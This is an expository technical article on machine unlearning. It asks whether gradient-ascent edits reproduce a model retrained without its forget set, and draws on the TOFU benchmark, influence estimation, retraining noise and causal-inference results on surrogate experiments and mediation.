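# When a gradient-ascent edit answers what a model would be without some of its training data

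## The question and the two models it compares

Machine unlearning means altering a trained model so that some of its training examples no longer influence it. The simplest method reverses the usual training step, raising the model's error on those examples instead of lowering it. Researchers often interpret the result as the model that would exist if those examples had never been in the training data. This is a causal claim, and checking it requires first specifying exactly which models it compares.

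For the *TOFU* benchmark, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. One of them, Carmen Montenegro, writes mostly historical fiction. The researchers then trained two smaller language models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on the 4,000 question-answer pairs until the models could answer most of the questions. Because no ordinary text mentions the invented authors, the models can have learned about them only from these pairs. Suppose someone now asks what genre such a model would name for Montenegro if it had never seen the 20 pairs about her. It would probably still name one. It might guess from the sound of her name, or from what the other 199 authors write, and the questioner wants to know what that guess would be.

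### Training as a procedure

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. The loss measures how badly the model does on an example with its current weights. For a question-answer pair, Maini and colleagues calculate the loss by taking the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the correct answer, then averaging over the tokens. Before averaging, a token predicted with certainty adds nothing and a token given a probability of one half adds about 0.69. The loss grows without limit as a token's probability falls towards zero.

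Training looks for weights that make the average loss small. It does so by gradient descent. The gradient of the loss, written $\nabla L$, is the list of its slopes, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each training step moves the weights a little the other way:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \nabla L(w_t; z_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the weights after $t$ steps, $z_t$ is the small batch of examples used at that step, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. In the TOFU experiments, each batch held 32 pairs and training went through the whole set five times, for a total of 625 steps.

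The formula evaluates the gradient at $w_t$, which depends on every earlier batch. An example's effect on the weights therefore depends on what the model had already learned when the example arrived. For this reason, we can treat training as a procedure $A$ that takes a dataset $D$, a starting point $w_0$ and an order $o$, and returns finished weights $A(D, w_0, o)$. *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Dai and Gifford, 2023) similarly describes training as a function of the data and of "exogenous noise", which covers whatever is left to chance. If training goes through $n$ examples $m$ times, there are $(n!)^m$ possible orders (Thudi, Deza and colleagues, 2021, *Unrolling SGD*), and in general each leads to different finished weights.

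The training data divides into a forget set $F$, which holds the examples whose absence is in question, and a retain set $R$, which holds all the others. In the smallest TOFU setting, $F$ covers two authors, or 40 pairs, and $R$ holds the remaining 3,960. The original model is $A(D, w_0, o)$. Running the same procedure on the retain set alone gives the retrained reference, $A(R, w_0, o')$, where $o'$ can be the old order with the forget examples removed. Maini and colleagues call this reference the retain model, and *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) calls it the oracle. The question about Montenegro is how the original model's answers differ from the retrained reference's.

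A "retrained" model can start from an already trained model instead of random numbers. The TOFU reference starts from the same general-purpose language model as the original did, since the invented authors entered only in the last stage of training. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, do something similar with made-up facts and small open models. They train their reference on the same stream of text with the forget set left out. A single replay gives only one of several possible models, because the computer's arithmetic does not repeat itself exactly. They also mixed the facts to be forgotten with other new facts worth keeping. If the forget set had come last and alone, the model saved just before it would have been the answer, with no further computation needed.

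### The edit

A gradient-ascent edit starts from the finished weights of the original model and takes steps with the sign reversed, using batches from the forget set only. In the notation of Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, with $\theta$ for the weights, the update is

$$\theta_i = \theta_{i-1} + \eta_i \nabla L(z_i, \theta_{i-1}), \qquad z_i \in F$$

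This update differs from a training step only in its plus sign. If the step is small, the loss on the batch changes by roughly $\eta_i \lVert \nabla L \rVert^2$, the step size times the squared length of the gradient, which can't be negative. So the loss on the forget set goes up, and the model gives less and less probability to "historical fiction" as the answer about Montenegro. The final weights are the edited model, a third model that researchers offer as a stand-in for the retrained reference.

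The gradient-ascent update has no term for the retain set, although every step changes weights that also affect the model's output on retained examples. Many versions therefore alternate ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set, or minimize the retain-set loss minus the forget-set loss. Someone also has to decide when to stop the ascent. Descent slows down as the loss approaches its minimum, but a language model's loss has no maximum at which ascent would settle.

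*Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to chosen passages of text in language models and set a stopping rule of this kind. Under its rule, a passage counts as forgotten once the model can reproduce no more of it than it typically can of text it has never seen. This is sensible for privacy, but it is much looser than requiring a match with the retrained reference. A model retrained without the passage may still predict it unusually well, for instance if the passage is a standard software licence and the retain set holds other copies.

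### Why anyone wants a substitute

People who want the retrained reference could train it, but retraining a large model is expensive. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about 500 million dollars of computing on the final training runs of the models it released, such as GPT-4.5. An edit costs almost nothing by comparison. With 40 pairs to forget, batches of 32 and five passes, the TOFU recipe takes at most ten updates. The original training took 625, and that was only a short fine-tuning stage after a much longer training run.

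The oldest use for such a substitute is handling deletion requests. European data-protection law gives people a right to have personal data erased, the "right to be forgotten", and a company that has trained a model on the data may have to act on the model too. Jang and colleagues cite Iruda, a chatbot that gave out real people's exact home addresses and bank account numbers and drew a lawsuit in 2021. Maini and colleagues consider a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and would rather not have a chatbot answer questions about them. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) adds expired or disputed licences and errors discovered after training. In each case, erasing the examples from the dataset does not change the trained model. Requests also keep coming, so retraining for each one would mean training more or less continuously.

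Other people want to know where a behaviour came from, not to delete anything. Dai and Gifford pose this as a counterfactual question, asking how different the output would look if the model had not been trained on a given piece of data. The direct way to find out is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing one example, retraining the model, and comparing the outputs. Doing this for whole groups of examples is called leave-group-out retraining. In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) study image generators and group the training data by artistic style or object class. They note that leave-group-out retraining takes $N+1$ trainings for $N$ groups, one for the original model and one for each group left out. They hope to help with assessing copyright, paying the people who supplied the data, and debugging. Isonuma and Titov ask which of eight datasets made a language model produce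 toxic, biased or untruthful text. The last two studies use unlearning instead of retraining, and rank the training data by how much the model's behaviour changes.

How closely the edited model must resemble the retrained reference depends on the use. After a deletion request, the edited model replaces the original, so it should resemble the reference on everything users might ask, including questions unrelated to the person who requested the deletion. Someone tracing toxic output needs to know only how that one kind of behaviour changes, and perhaps only how a few suspect datasets rank. The right dataset could still rank first even if the edited model resembles the reference poorly overall.

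### Finished weights and the history behind them

Why should anyone expect the edit to work? The best argument comes from writing out what training does, as Thudi, Deza and colleagues do in *Unrolling SGD*. Two steps are enough to see it. Let training use example $a$ and then example $b$. Write $g_a$ and $g_b$ for their gradients at the starting weights, and $H_b$ for the Hessian of the loss on $b$, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes as the weights move. Then, to a good approximation for small steps,

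$$w_2 \approx w_0 - \eta g_a - \eta g_b + \eta^2 H_b\, g_a$$

Training without $a$ would have given $w_0 - \eta g_b$. Adding $\eta g_a$ back to the finished weights therefore comes close to undoing the effect of $a$. If the loss had no curvature, $H_b$ would be zero and the edit would undo that effect exactly.

The remaining term, $\eta^2 H_b\, g_a$, is the influence that $a$ had on what the model then learned from $b$. Training on $a$ first changed the model's parameters, so the step it took on $b$ was different. Over a real training run such terms accumulate, and each depends on the order of the examples. With examples processed one at a time, computing all the terms that involve one example would take about as much compute as training itself.

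The usual gradient-ascent edit also departs from this argument by adding back gradients taken at the finished weights instead of the starting weights. At the finished weights, the gradient for a well-learned example may be close to zero.

So the edit changes the current weights, but the question is about the training that produced them. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the same weights can come from different datasets, even ones with no example in common, because a training step uses only the average gradient of a batch and another batch may have the same average. They compare this to a Lego castle built from borrowed bricks. If one friend wants a brick back and another friend owns an identical one that could have gone in the same spot, inspecting the castle will not reveal whose brick was used. They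 conclude that a claim to have unlearned something can rest only on the algorithm someone ran, not on the resulting weights.

That conclusion is about what a company could prove to an auditor. The counterfactual question is still meaningful, because the retrained reference is itself defined by a procedure. But the conclusion does point to a problem for any attempt to reach that reference from the finished weights. For example, a model with a single weight $w$ and a loss of $\tfrac12 (w - z)^2$ on an example with value $z$ settles on the average of its training data. Training ends at $w = 2$ both on a dataset of 4, 2 and 0 and on a dataset of 4 and 0. Retraining without the 4 gives $w = 1$ for the larger dataset and $w = 0$ for the smaller.

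For any given learning rate, the edit gives the same result in both cases. The weight starts at 2, the gradient on the forgotten example is $2 - 4 = -2$, and one ascent step moves the weight to $2 - 2\eta$. A learning rate of one half gives the right answer for the larger dataset and a learning rate of 1 gives it for the smaller, so no single learning rate is right for both. Choosing the right one requires knowing the number of other training examples, which can't be determined from the finished weight and the forget set alone.

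## Stating exactly which counterfactual is meant

In the one-weight example, "retraining without the 4" could mean only one thing, because the loss has a single minimum and training always reaches it. With a neural network, the phrase could mean several things. Someone who removes the 20 pairs about Montenegro can let the training run get slightly shorter, or replace them with other pairs to keep it at 625 steps. They can keep the old random seed or draw a new one. They can measure the probability the model gives to "historical fiction" or check which genre it names. Each combination is a different estimand, meaning the exact quantity a study sets out to learn, and an edit may approximate one closely but not another.

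### Three choices

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reduce these decisions to three. The behaviour $B$ is a number measured on the model, such as its loss on a question. The intervention $\mathcal{P}$ is the change made to the data or to the training objective. The training process $\mathcal{T}$ turns that change into a new model. Together they fix the influence of training example $k$ on a query $q$:

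$$I(q,k) = \mathbb{E}\big[B(q;\theta_k^{\text{cf}}) - B(q;\theta_D)\big]$$

Here $\theta_D$ is the original model's weights, $\theta_k^{\text{cf}}$ is the weights of the counterfactual model, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over any randomness in training.

The retrained reference comes from deleting the forget set and running the full training again. A gradient-ascent edit starts from the finished weights and takes a few steps with the sign of the loss on the forget set reversed. The two therefore differ by definition in two of the three choices, the intervention and the process.

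Full retraining without some of the data can mean training on less data or replacing what was removed. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) do both in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Their original language model trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, while its reference trained only on the English and so had half as much training. For a second reference, meant to lack multiplication and division, they replaced the removed arithmetic with extra English text and kept the run at 1,000 steps.

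Li and colleagues call it specification mismatch when two methods target different quantities, and approximation error when a method misses the quantity it targets. Two methods that disagree can both be exactly right if their specifications differ, but at least one is wrong if they share a specification. More computation can reduce approximation error but not specification mismatch. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) also treats separating the target from the approximation as a major lesson of recent work. It adds that a system gathering its own data might have collected different examples later if it had never seen a given one, so "the same data minus one" may not describe any history it could have had.

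### An experiment with exact answers

To see how much the choices matter on their own, Li and colleagues used a model whose counterfactuals they could compute almost exactly. The model was logistic regression, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the pixels, trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. With a small penalty on large weights, the loss has a single minimum, so training ends in the same place whatever the seed.

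They trained on 20,000 pictures. For each of 1,000 query pictures, they ranked 1,000 training pictures by influence, changed one of the three choices, and ranked them again. Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well the two rankings agree, from 0 for unrelated rankings to 1 for identical ones.

| Choice varied | Rankings compared | Kendall's $\tau$ | Overlap of top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 93% |
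| Behaviour | Loss and logit | 0.408 | 79% |
| Intervention | Removal and very slight upweighting | 0.980 | 94% |
| Intervention | Removal and strong upweighting | 0.771 | 59% |
| Process | One gradient step and five steps | 0.957 | 91% |
| Process | One gradient step and re-optimization | 0.043 | 38% |

The logit is the raw score of the class in question, and the hard margin is that score minus the highest score among the other classes. A training image that raises all ten scores equally raises the logit but does not change the loss, which helps explain why the rankings by logit and by loss agree so loosely.

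The last row matters most for gradient ascent. To first order, an ascent step on an example has the opposite effect to a descent step, so it produces the same ranking with the signs reversed. That ranking is almost unrelated to the one from re-optimizing the model to a new minimum. A model with two weights shows how the rankings can differ. Suppose the loss has curvature 1 along the first weight and 0.01 along the second. Example $a$ has a gradient of 1 on the first weight, and example $b$ has a gradient of 0.1 on the second. One step moves the model ten times as far for $a$ as for $b$. Re-optimizing moves it by the gradient divided by the curvature, which is 1 for $a$ and 10 for $b$, so $b$ now ranks above $a$.

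Li and colleagues computed the re-optimized response with an influence function, a first-order estimate that uses the inverse of the Hessian, and added a damping term of 0.01 to limit movement in flat directions. The damping probably doesn't cause the disagreement, since very heavy damping would make the formula agree with a single step. The 38% overlap is more encouraging because chance would give only 5%, so a single step still identifies a fair share of the most influential pictures. This may be enough for drawing up a list of suspect examples, but it is weak evidence about whether one edited model could stand in for the reference.

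When they held the specification fixed instead, each first-order estimate generally agreed less with its exact counterpart as the step or the upweighting grew, which is ordinary approximation error.

In a check on a small neural network trained on CIFAR-10, comparing one step with re-optimization gave a similar figure, 0.058. But there the rankings from removal and upweighting were also unrelated, with $\tau$ of −0.05 and 0.06. These two methods agreed on the sign of an example's influence only 5 to 11% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance, so a numerical problem may be part of the cause, perhaps along with the network's many minima.

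*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) distinguishes an example's contribution, which is how it affected the model through training, from the model's sensitivity to it, which is how much the finished model would respond to it now. To measure sensitivity, one trains the finished model further, once on all the data and once without the example, and compares the results. The retrained reference concerns contribution, while a gradient-ascent edit concerns sensitivity because it too starts from the finished weights.

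### One run or all possible runs

Logistic regression with a single minimum has no retraining noise, the difference between two models trained on the same data with different seeds, orders or hardware effects. Neural networks do. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write a model's output on a query, after training on a subset $S$ of the data with random seed $\xi$, as

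$$f(S,\xi) = F(S) + \varepsilon(S,\xi)$$

where $F(S)$ is the average output over seeds and $\varepsilon$ is the noise. They trained many image classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10. For the median query, the variance due to the seed was 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of subset; for two small language models the ratio was below 0.4.

At a ratio of 3.43, a method that predicted every average $F(S)$ perfectly would, by their formula, correlate at only about 0.48 with the outputs of single retrained models. Averaging five runs per subset would raise the correlation to 0.77. An edited model may therefore differ from one retrained model no more than a second retrained model would.

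One solution is to hold the noise fixed. The counterfactual run has the same starting weights and data order as the original, and the removed examples stay in their batches with a weight of zero, so only the data can make a difference. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calls this single-model attribution. It corresponds to asking what *this* model would have been without the examples. The alternative is to ask how a newly trained model would behave on average over seeds. Anyone who could answer the single-run question for every seed could average the answers to get this population answer, but the average does not determine what any particular run would have done.

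Ilyas and Engstrom show that the single-run question can have a predictable answer. They traced each example's effect through every step of training. When they dropped random 1% portions of CIFAR-10 and retrained, their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses. But their method requires the whole training run, and the run must be smooth enough that a small change in the data has a proportionate effect. They note that many standard training routines are not smooth enough.

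In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) show that a small change during training can have a disproportionately large effect on the final network. They copied a network partway through training, changed one copy very slightly, and trained both on the same batches in the same order, with every source of randomness held fixed. Early in training, altering a single weight was enough to send the copies to different solutions. The loss rose along the straight line between their final weights, a sign that they lay in separate valleys of the loss. Changes of the same size made later had much less effect, and networks that started from pretrained weights were orders of magnitude more stable.

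Removing an example is also a small change to the weights, made at the first batch where the example would have appeared. So when training starts from random weights, keeping the seed and order doesn't guarantee that the counterfactual run stays close to the original. Part of the difference may come from what the example taught, and part from changing the run at all, since removing an unrelated example could have moved it just as far. The single-run question is therefore well defined, but its answer can tell us little about the example. This is less of a problem for TOFU, since its models start from pretrained weights.

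The population question avoids this but requires many runs. *f-INE* (2025) gives a practical reason for doing them: someone who deletes data because it seemed unimportant in one run may find that the next run performs worse. The paper therefore defines influence by a statistical test between distributions of outcomes instead of by one pair of models.

### When the spread changes and the average does not

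An average can also miss some of the data's effects. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as one draw from a distribution over finished models, which the dataset determines. An example's influence can then be defined as any measure of the difference between the distributions with and without it. This could be the change in mean or variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

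Under this view, the counterfactual for Montenegro is a tally of answers from many models retrained without her pairs. Of a hundred such models, perhaps forty would output fantasy, thirty historical fiction, and the rest something else. Nearly all the original models would output historical fiction, because the pairs determined the answer.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues demonstrate such an effect by fitting curves to a handful of points. Removing the point $x_{30}$ shifts the average prediction at a test location the most. Removing its neighbour $x_{31}$ shifts the average only modestly but makes the fitted curves disagree far more, and $x_{31}$ is the most influential point by Wasserstein distance. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, they found training examples whose removal made the runs agree more while barely moving the mean, and retraining confirmed this effect.

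They also ranked random subsets of the training data by their effect on the mean and by their effect on the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by 8% in one setting and 11% in the other, about as much as two unrelated rankings would. Some of the mismatch may be measurement error, because they trained 50 models per subset and a variance estimated from 50 runs is typically off by around 20%.

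An edit that shifts every original model by about the same amount can move their average to match that of the retrained models, but it leaves the spread unchanged. If training on the forget set had made the original models' answers more alike, the retrained models will disagree with each other more than the edited ones do.

Noise can also explain a failed comparison. Earlier researchers had found that influence functions could not predict the result of leaving out one example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues repeated the test with a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, using a method that follows the effect of an example through training. The correlation between prediction and outcome was close to zero for individual retrained models, but approached 90% when the outcomes were averaged over hundreds of seeds. Leaving out one example did have an effect, but it was tiny compared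 with the noise.

### Four levels of match

Even with the counterfactual specified, "the edited model matches the retrained reference" can mean that they match in their weights, their predictions on a test set, the distribution of their predictions over runs, or their response to further training.

Matching weights is the strictest demand. The formal definition that Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, start from applies it to whole distributions of models. For every set $O$ of possible models, it requires

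$$\Pr[\text{edited} \in O] \le e^{\epsilon}\, \Pr[\text{retrained} \in O] + \delta$$

and the same with the two sides exchanged. With $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ at zero, the distributions are identical. Georgiev and colleagues think large networks probably can't satisfy the definition in full, and checking it would mean comparing distributions over millions or billions of weights. It is also stricter than most users need. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights and leaves every prediction the same.

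Comparing predictions on a test set takes less compute, but here gradient ascent runs into what Georgiev and colleagues call the missing targets problem. Ascent should stop on each forgotten example when the loss reaches the retrained model's loss on that example. That value differs between examples and is unknown without retraining, so ascent goes too far on some examples and not far enough on others. Because these errors can cancel, the average loss over the forget set can match the retrained model's even when the losses on individual examples don't.

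Georgiev and colleagues compare edited and retrained models with a measure called KLoM. For each input, it computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the classifier's margins across many edited models and the distribution across many retrained ones, which is zero when the two are identical. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues apply it to gradient ascent, using 100 edited and 100 retrained models. A model that guesses at random would pass a test that checks only whether it treats forgotten examples like unseen ones, but KLoM would detect the failure because it compares the model with retrained ones. Because KLoM is computed one input at a time, however, it can miss differences in how a model's answers to several questions relate to each other.

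A model can match the reference's predictions and still differ in how it learns. Lee and colleagues tested this on their English and Korean model, which had 100 million weights. They trained it to match the outputs of the English-only reference on both English and Korean text until the difference was close to zero. They trained a second model in the same way, starting from random weights. Then they trained both models and the reference on Korean for 500 steps. The reference and the model that started from random weights learned Korean slowly, at similar rates. The model that started from the original weights learned it much faster, because its knowledge of Korean had survived in the weights without showing in the outputs. The arithmetic experiment gave the same pattern. A gradient-ascent edit also starts from the original weights, and it has no reference outputs to match.

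## Causal theory: when an experiment on one variable answers a question about another

A gradient-ascent edit is a kind of experiment in which someone changes a model's weights and observes its outputs. But the retrained reference differs from the original model in its training data, which the experiment doesn't change. Medical researchers often have the same problem when they want to know the effect of something they can't control and have to experiment on something related to it. Causal inference, the study of how data and assumptions can establish cause and effect, gives exact conditions under which an experiment on one variable answers a question about another.

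### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A causal model has a rule for each variable that computes its value from other variables and chance. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (Hünermund and Bareinboim, 2019) uses the example of schooling and earnings. Social background influences both, so comparing people with more and less schooling mixes the effect of schooling with the effect of background. To isolate the effect of schooling, we replace the rule that normally determines it with a constant, such as 12 years, and leave the rule for earnings unchanged. The do-operator, written $do(x)$, stands for this replacement. $P(y \mid do(x))$ is the distribution of earnings if everyone had 12 years of schooling, while $P(y \mid x)$ is the distribution among people who actually have 12 years.

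A causal graph has an arrow into each variable from every variable that appears in its rule, but it leaves out the rules themselves. Setting schooling to 12 years removes every arrow into schooling. Identifying an effect means showing that the graph and the available data determine it uniquely, whatever the rules are. Finding two models that have the same graph and imply the same available data, but give different values for the effect, proves that the effect is not identifiable.

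### Diet, cholesterol and heart disease

Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Causal Inference by Surrogate Experiments*, ask when experiments on one variable, $Z$, identify the effect of another variable, $X$, on an outcome $Y$. They call these surrogate experiments, and they call an effect that can be identified this way z-identifiable. In their example, $X$ is cholesterol level and $Y$ is heart disease. Researchers can't set a person's cholesterol directly, but they can assign diets ($Z$) at random. Diet affects cholesterol, which affects heart disease. Unmeasured factors may also influence both diet and cholesterol, or both diet and heart disease.

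The diet experiment is enough to find the effect of cholesterol:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = P(y \mid do(x), do(z)) = P(y \mid x, do(z)) = \frac{P(y, x \mid do(z))}{P(x \mid do(z))}$$

The first step holds because diet affects heart disease only through cholesterol, so once an intervention fixes cholesterol at $x$, assigning a diet as well doesn't change the risk of heart disease. The second step replaces setting cholesterol with observing it. When researchers assign the diet, the unmeasured factors no longer influence it, so they no longer create a misleading link between cholesterol and heart disease. The rate of heart disease among people whose cholesterol is $x$ is therefore the rate that setting everyone's cholesterol to $x$ would produce. The last step is the definition of conditional probability.

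Suppose 1,000 people follow the assigned diet, 400 of them have high cholesterol, and 80 of those 400 develop heart disease. The formula gives $0.08 / 0.40 = 0.2$, so high cholesterol would lead to heart disease in 20% of people. One diet is enough in principle, and if the graph is right, any other diet must give the same answer. Bareinboim and Pearl note that researchers would still need several diets in practice to get enough people at each cholesterol level.

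Their Theorem 3 covers the general case. Given observational data and experiments on a set of variables $Z$, the effect of $X$ on $Y$ is z-identifiable if and only if it is already identifiable without the experiments, or some subset $Z'$ of $Z$ meets two conditions:

- (i) $X$ intercepts every directed path from $Z'$ to $Y$, meaning every route that follows the arrows forwards.
- (ii) The effect of $X$ on $Y$ is identifiable in the graph that remains after removing all arrows into $Z'$.

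The diet experiment meets both conditions. It would fail condition (ii) if an unmeasured habit such as exercise affected both cholesterol and heart disease, because assigning diets would leave that connection in place. The theorem makes the conditions necessary as well as sufficient, so no analysis of the same data could then find the effect from the graph alone. An extra assumption about the rules might still make it possible. If each unit of cholesterol added the same amount of risk for everyone, dividing the diet's effect on risk by its effect on cholesterol would give cholesterol's effect on risk despite the exercise.

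### The training graph

The graph for training a model is a chain:

$$D \rightarrow W \rightarrow Y$$

The dataset $D$, the starting point, the data order and hardware effects together determine the weights $W$, and the weights determine the behaviour $Y$. *Explain, Then Forget* (2026) draws a larger causal graph for recommender systems and writes retraining as an intervention that replaces a user history $H$ with the retained history $H_r$. The paper's unlearning method instead intervenes close to the output and leaves the model unchanged, which the paper describes as an approximation.

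In the training graph, we want to know the effect of the dataset $D$ on the behaviour $Y$, but we experiment on the weights $W$. Condition (i) fails because it requires $D$ to intercept every path from $W$ to $Y$, and $W$ affects $Y$ directly. Unlike diet, which is upstream of cholesterol, the weights are downstream of the data. Bareinboim and Pearl's Corollary 2 covers this case. It shows that if every variable open to experiment lies on a causal path from $X$ to $Y$, the experiments can't identify an effect of $X$ on $Y$ that observational data leaves unidentified.

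What a model would be without some of its training data depends on the rule by which data produces weights, and an intervention on the weights deletes that rule. Similarly, a surgeon who repairs a smoker's lungs can learn how the patient fares with the repaired lungs, but not what the lungs would have been like if the patient had never smoked.

An experiment upstream of the data could meet condition (i). For example, researchers could change the filter that decides which documents enter the dataset, as long as the filter affects behaviour only through the data. They would then have to train a model on the resulting dataset, so this would save them nothing.

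The chain also makes it possible to separate what an edit can supply from what it can't. For any dataset $d$,

$$\begin{aligned}
P(y \mid do(d)) &= \sum_w P(w \mid do(d))\, P(y \mid w, do(d)) \\
&= \sum_w P(w \mid do(d))\, P(y \mid do(w))
\end{aligned}$$

The first line splits the probability of a behaviour according to which weights training produces. The second line uses two facts about the graph. Nothing that affects the weights also affects the behaviour by another route, so observing $w$ and setting $w$ give the same probability of the behaviour. The data affects behaviour only through the weights, so $do(d)$ makes no difference once $w$ is fixed.

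The factor $P(y \mid do(w))$ describes how a model with weights $w$ behaves. Anyone who has the weights can measure this by running the model, and an edit supplies the factor for one value of $w$, the edited weights. The factor $P(w \mid do(d))$ describes which weights training on $d$ would produce, so finding it requires knowledge of training. For the retrained reference, $d$ is the retain set $R$. This second factor puts all its probability on a single set of weights if the starting point, data order and arithmetic are all fixed, and otherwise spreads it over many.

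The one-weight model of the first section proves that the result of retraining is not identifiable from experiments on the weight. Its two datasets have the same forget set, the same finished weight and the same behaviour at every value of the weight, but retraining gives different answers. Testing every possible edit would therefore not show which answer was right. One ascent step with a learning rate of $1/(n-1)$ is right in both cases, but choosing that rate requires knowing that training ends at the average of $n$ examples, a fact about training that experiments on the weight alone could not reveal.

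Tikka and Karvanen (2018), in *Surrogate Outcomes and Transportability*, derive a similar formula for combining an old experiment with observational data. The old experiment manipulated a treatment $t$ and recorded an intermediate variable $m$, but not the final outcome:

$$P(y \mid do(t)) = \sum_m P(m \mid do(t))\, P(y \mid t, m)$$

The experiment shows how the treatment changes $m$, and the observational data shows how $y$ depends on $m$. The equivalent for a language model would be to retrain it on the retain set and save the weights without testing them, since anyone could test them later. An edit instead supplies the second half of the formula, how $y$ depends on $m$, which was already easy to get.

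### Where the medical comparison breaks down

In medicine, the usual obstacle is confounding, where an unmeasured factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. It matters little here because the trainer chooses the dataset. In the training graph nothing else affects both $D$ and $Y$, so $P(y \mid do(d))$ equals $P(y \mid d)$, the behaviour of models actually trained on $d$. Strictly speaking, the effect is already identifiable from observational data, and Corollary 2 does not rule anything out.

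But for the retain set, that observational data would consist of models trained only on it, and there are none. The reasoning behind the corollary still applies, because setting the weights can't reveal which weights training without the forget set would have produced.

Comparing models that different companies trained on different data would bring back confounding, because the companies probably also used different architectures and amounts of computation. *Rewriting History* (2025) instead makes controlled changes to the documents used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, and measures how the model's behaviour changes.

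Training also differs from medicine in that its operator can read every line of the program, while nobody knows the exact rules by which diet changes cholesterol. Hünermund and Bareinboim point out that every counterfactual can be computed from a fully specified causal model. For training, the obvious way to do this is to run the program on the retain set. The obstacle is the compute this takes, and a gradient-ascent edit is an attempt to get the same weights with less. The results about graphs don't depend on the rules behind the arrows, so they don't rule out such a shortcut, but any justification for it has to come from the particular rules of training.

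### Setting the weights to what they would have been

Researchers who study mediation, meaning the routes by which a cause has its effect, already have an estimand that closely resembles the aim of an edit. They ask what the outcome would be if a mediator took the value it would have had without the exposure. *Proximal Inference for Indirect and Intervening Effects in Population Interventions* (2025) writes the effect of an exposure $A$ in two parts:

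$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[Y - Y(0)] ={}& \mathbb{E}[Y(A, M(A)) - Y(A, M(0))] \\
&+ \mathbb{E}[Y(A, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0))]
\end{aligned}$$

$M(a)$ is the value of the mediator when the exposure is $a$, and $Y(a, m)$ is the outcome when the exposure is $a$ and the mediator is $m$. The first part on the right, the population intervention indirect effect, is the effect of the exposure through the mediator, and the second part is its effect through all other routes.

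Here the exposure is training on the forget set and the mediator is the weights. For a language model on its own, the whole effect passes through the weights, so the second part is zero. If a chatbot also searches a store of documents, the same data can affect its answers through the store. Suppose its developer retrains the model without a Wikipedia article about a private individual but leaves the article in the store. The chatbot can still find the article and answer questions about that person, and even a perfect edit of the weights would not prevent this.

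In medicine, identifying the indirect effect requires an assumption that no experiment can test, because no patient can have the exposure and also the mediator value they would have had without it. A software developer who has the retrained weights can build this combination and measure what it does.

The mediator estimand is therefore the right one for an edit, but the intervention it describes is difficult to carry out. As *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) explains, even someone who could set a mediator to any value could not set it to $M(0)$, because nobody learns what that value is. Similarly, a person editing a model can write any numbers into the weights but doesn't know which numbers retraining would have produced.

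A less demanding response is to draw the mediator from the distribution it has among unexposed individuals. Correa and Bareinboim (2020), in *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions*, call this a stochastic intervention, which gives a variable a new distribution. Their example is a policy that cuts smoking among people under 21 by 90%. An atomic intervention sets a variable to a constant, as a total ban on smoking would, and a conditional one sets it according to other variables, as requiring tutoring for students with low grades would. The paper extends the rules for surrogate experiments to all three types.

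Let $W'$ be the weights in the model that people actually use, normally a copy of the finished weights $W$. An edit is a conditional intervention that replaces the copying with a function, $W' = g(W, F)$. Answering the question about all possible retraining runs instead requires a stochastic intervention, which draws $W'$ from $P(w \mid do(R))$. The two interventions have the same effect on every behaviour if applying $g$ to many original models, trained with different seeds, reproduces the distribution of retrained weights. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should use the term "machine unlearning" only when the updated model matches the retrained one in this sense, at least approximately. It argues that other ways of changing a model's outputs may be useful but are not equivalent.

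In medicine, researchers can often learn the distribution of $M(0)$ from people who were never exposed. Wen, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Causal effects of intervening variables in settings with unmeasured confounding*, study whether deaths would fall if doctors prescribed opioids to patients with chronic pain as though they had none. Ignoring other characteristics of the patients, their formula for average survival under this policy is

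$$\sum_m P(m \mid A = 0) \sum_a \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A = a, M = m]\, P(A = a)$$

where $A = 0$ means no chronic pain. The factor $P(m \mid A = 0)$ comes from the prescriptions of patients without pain. For a language model, those patients correspond to retrained models, so the formula needs the very thing an edit is supposed to replace. It also requires every combination of exposure and mediator to have some chance of occurring, an assumption called positivity. Large models are unlikely to meet it in practice, because training on the full data and on the retain set would rarely produce exactly the same weights.

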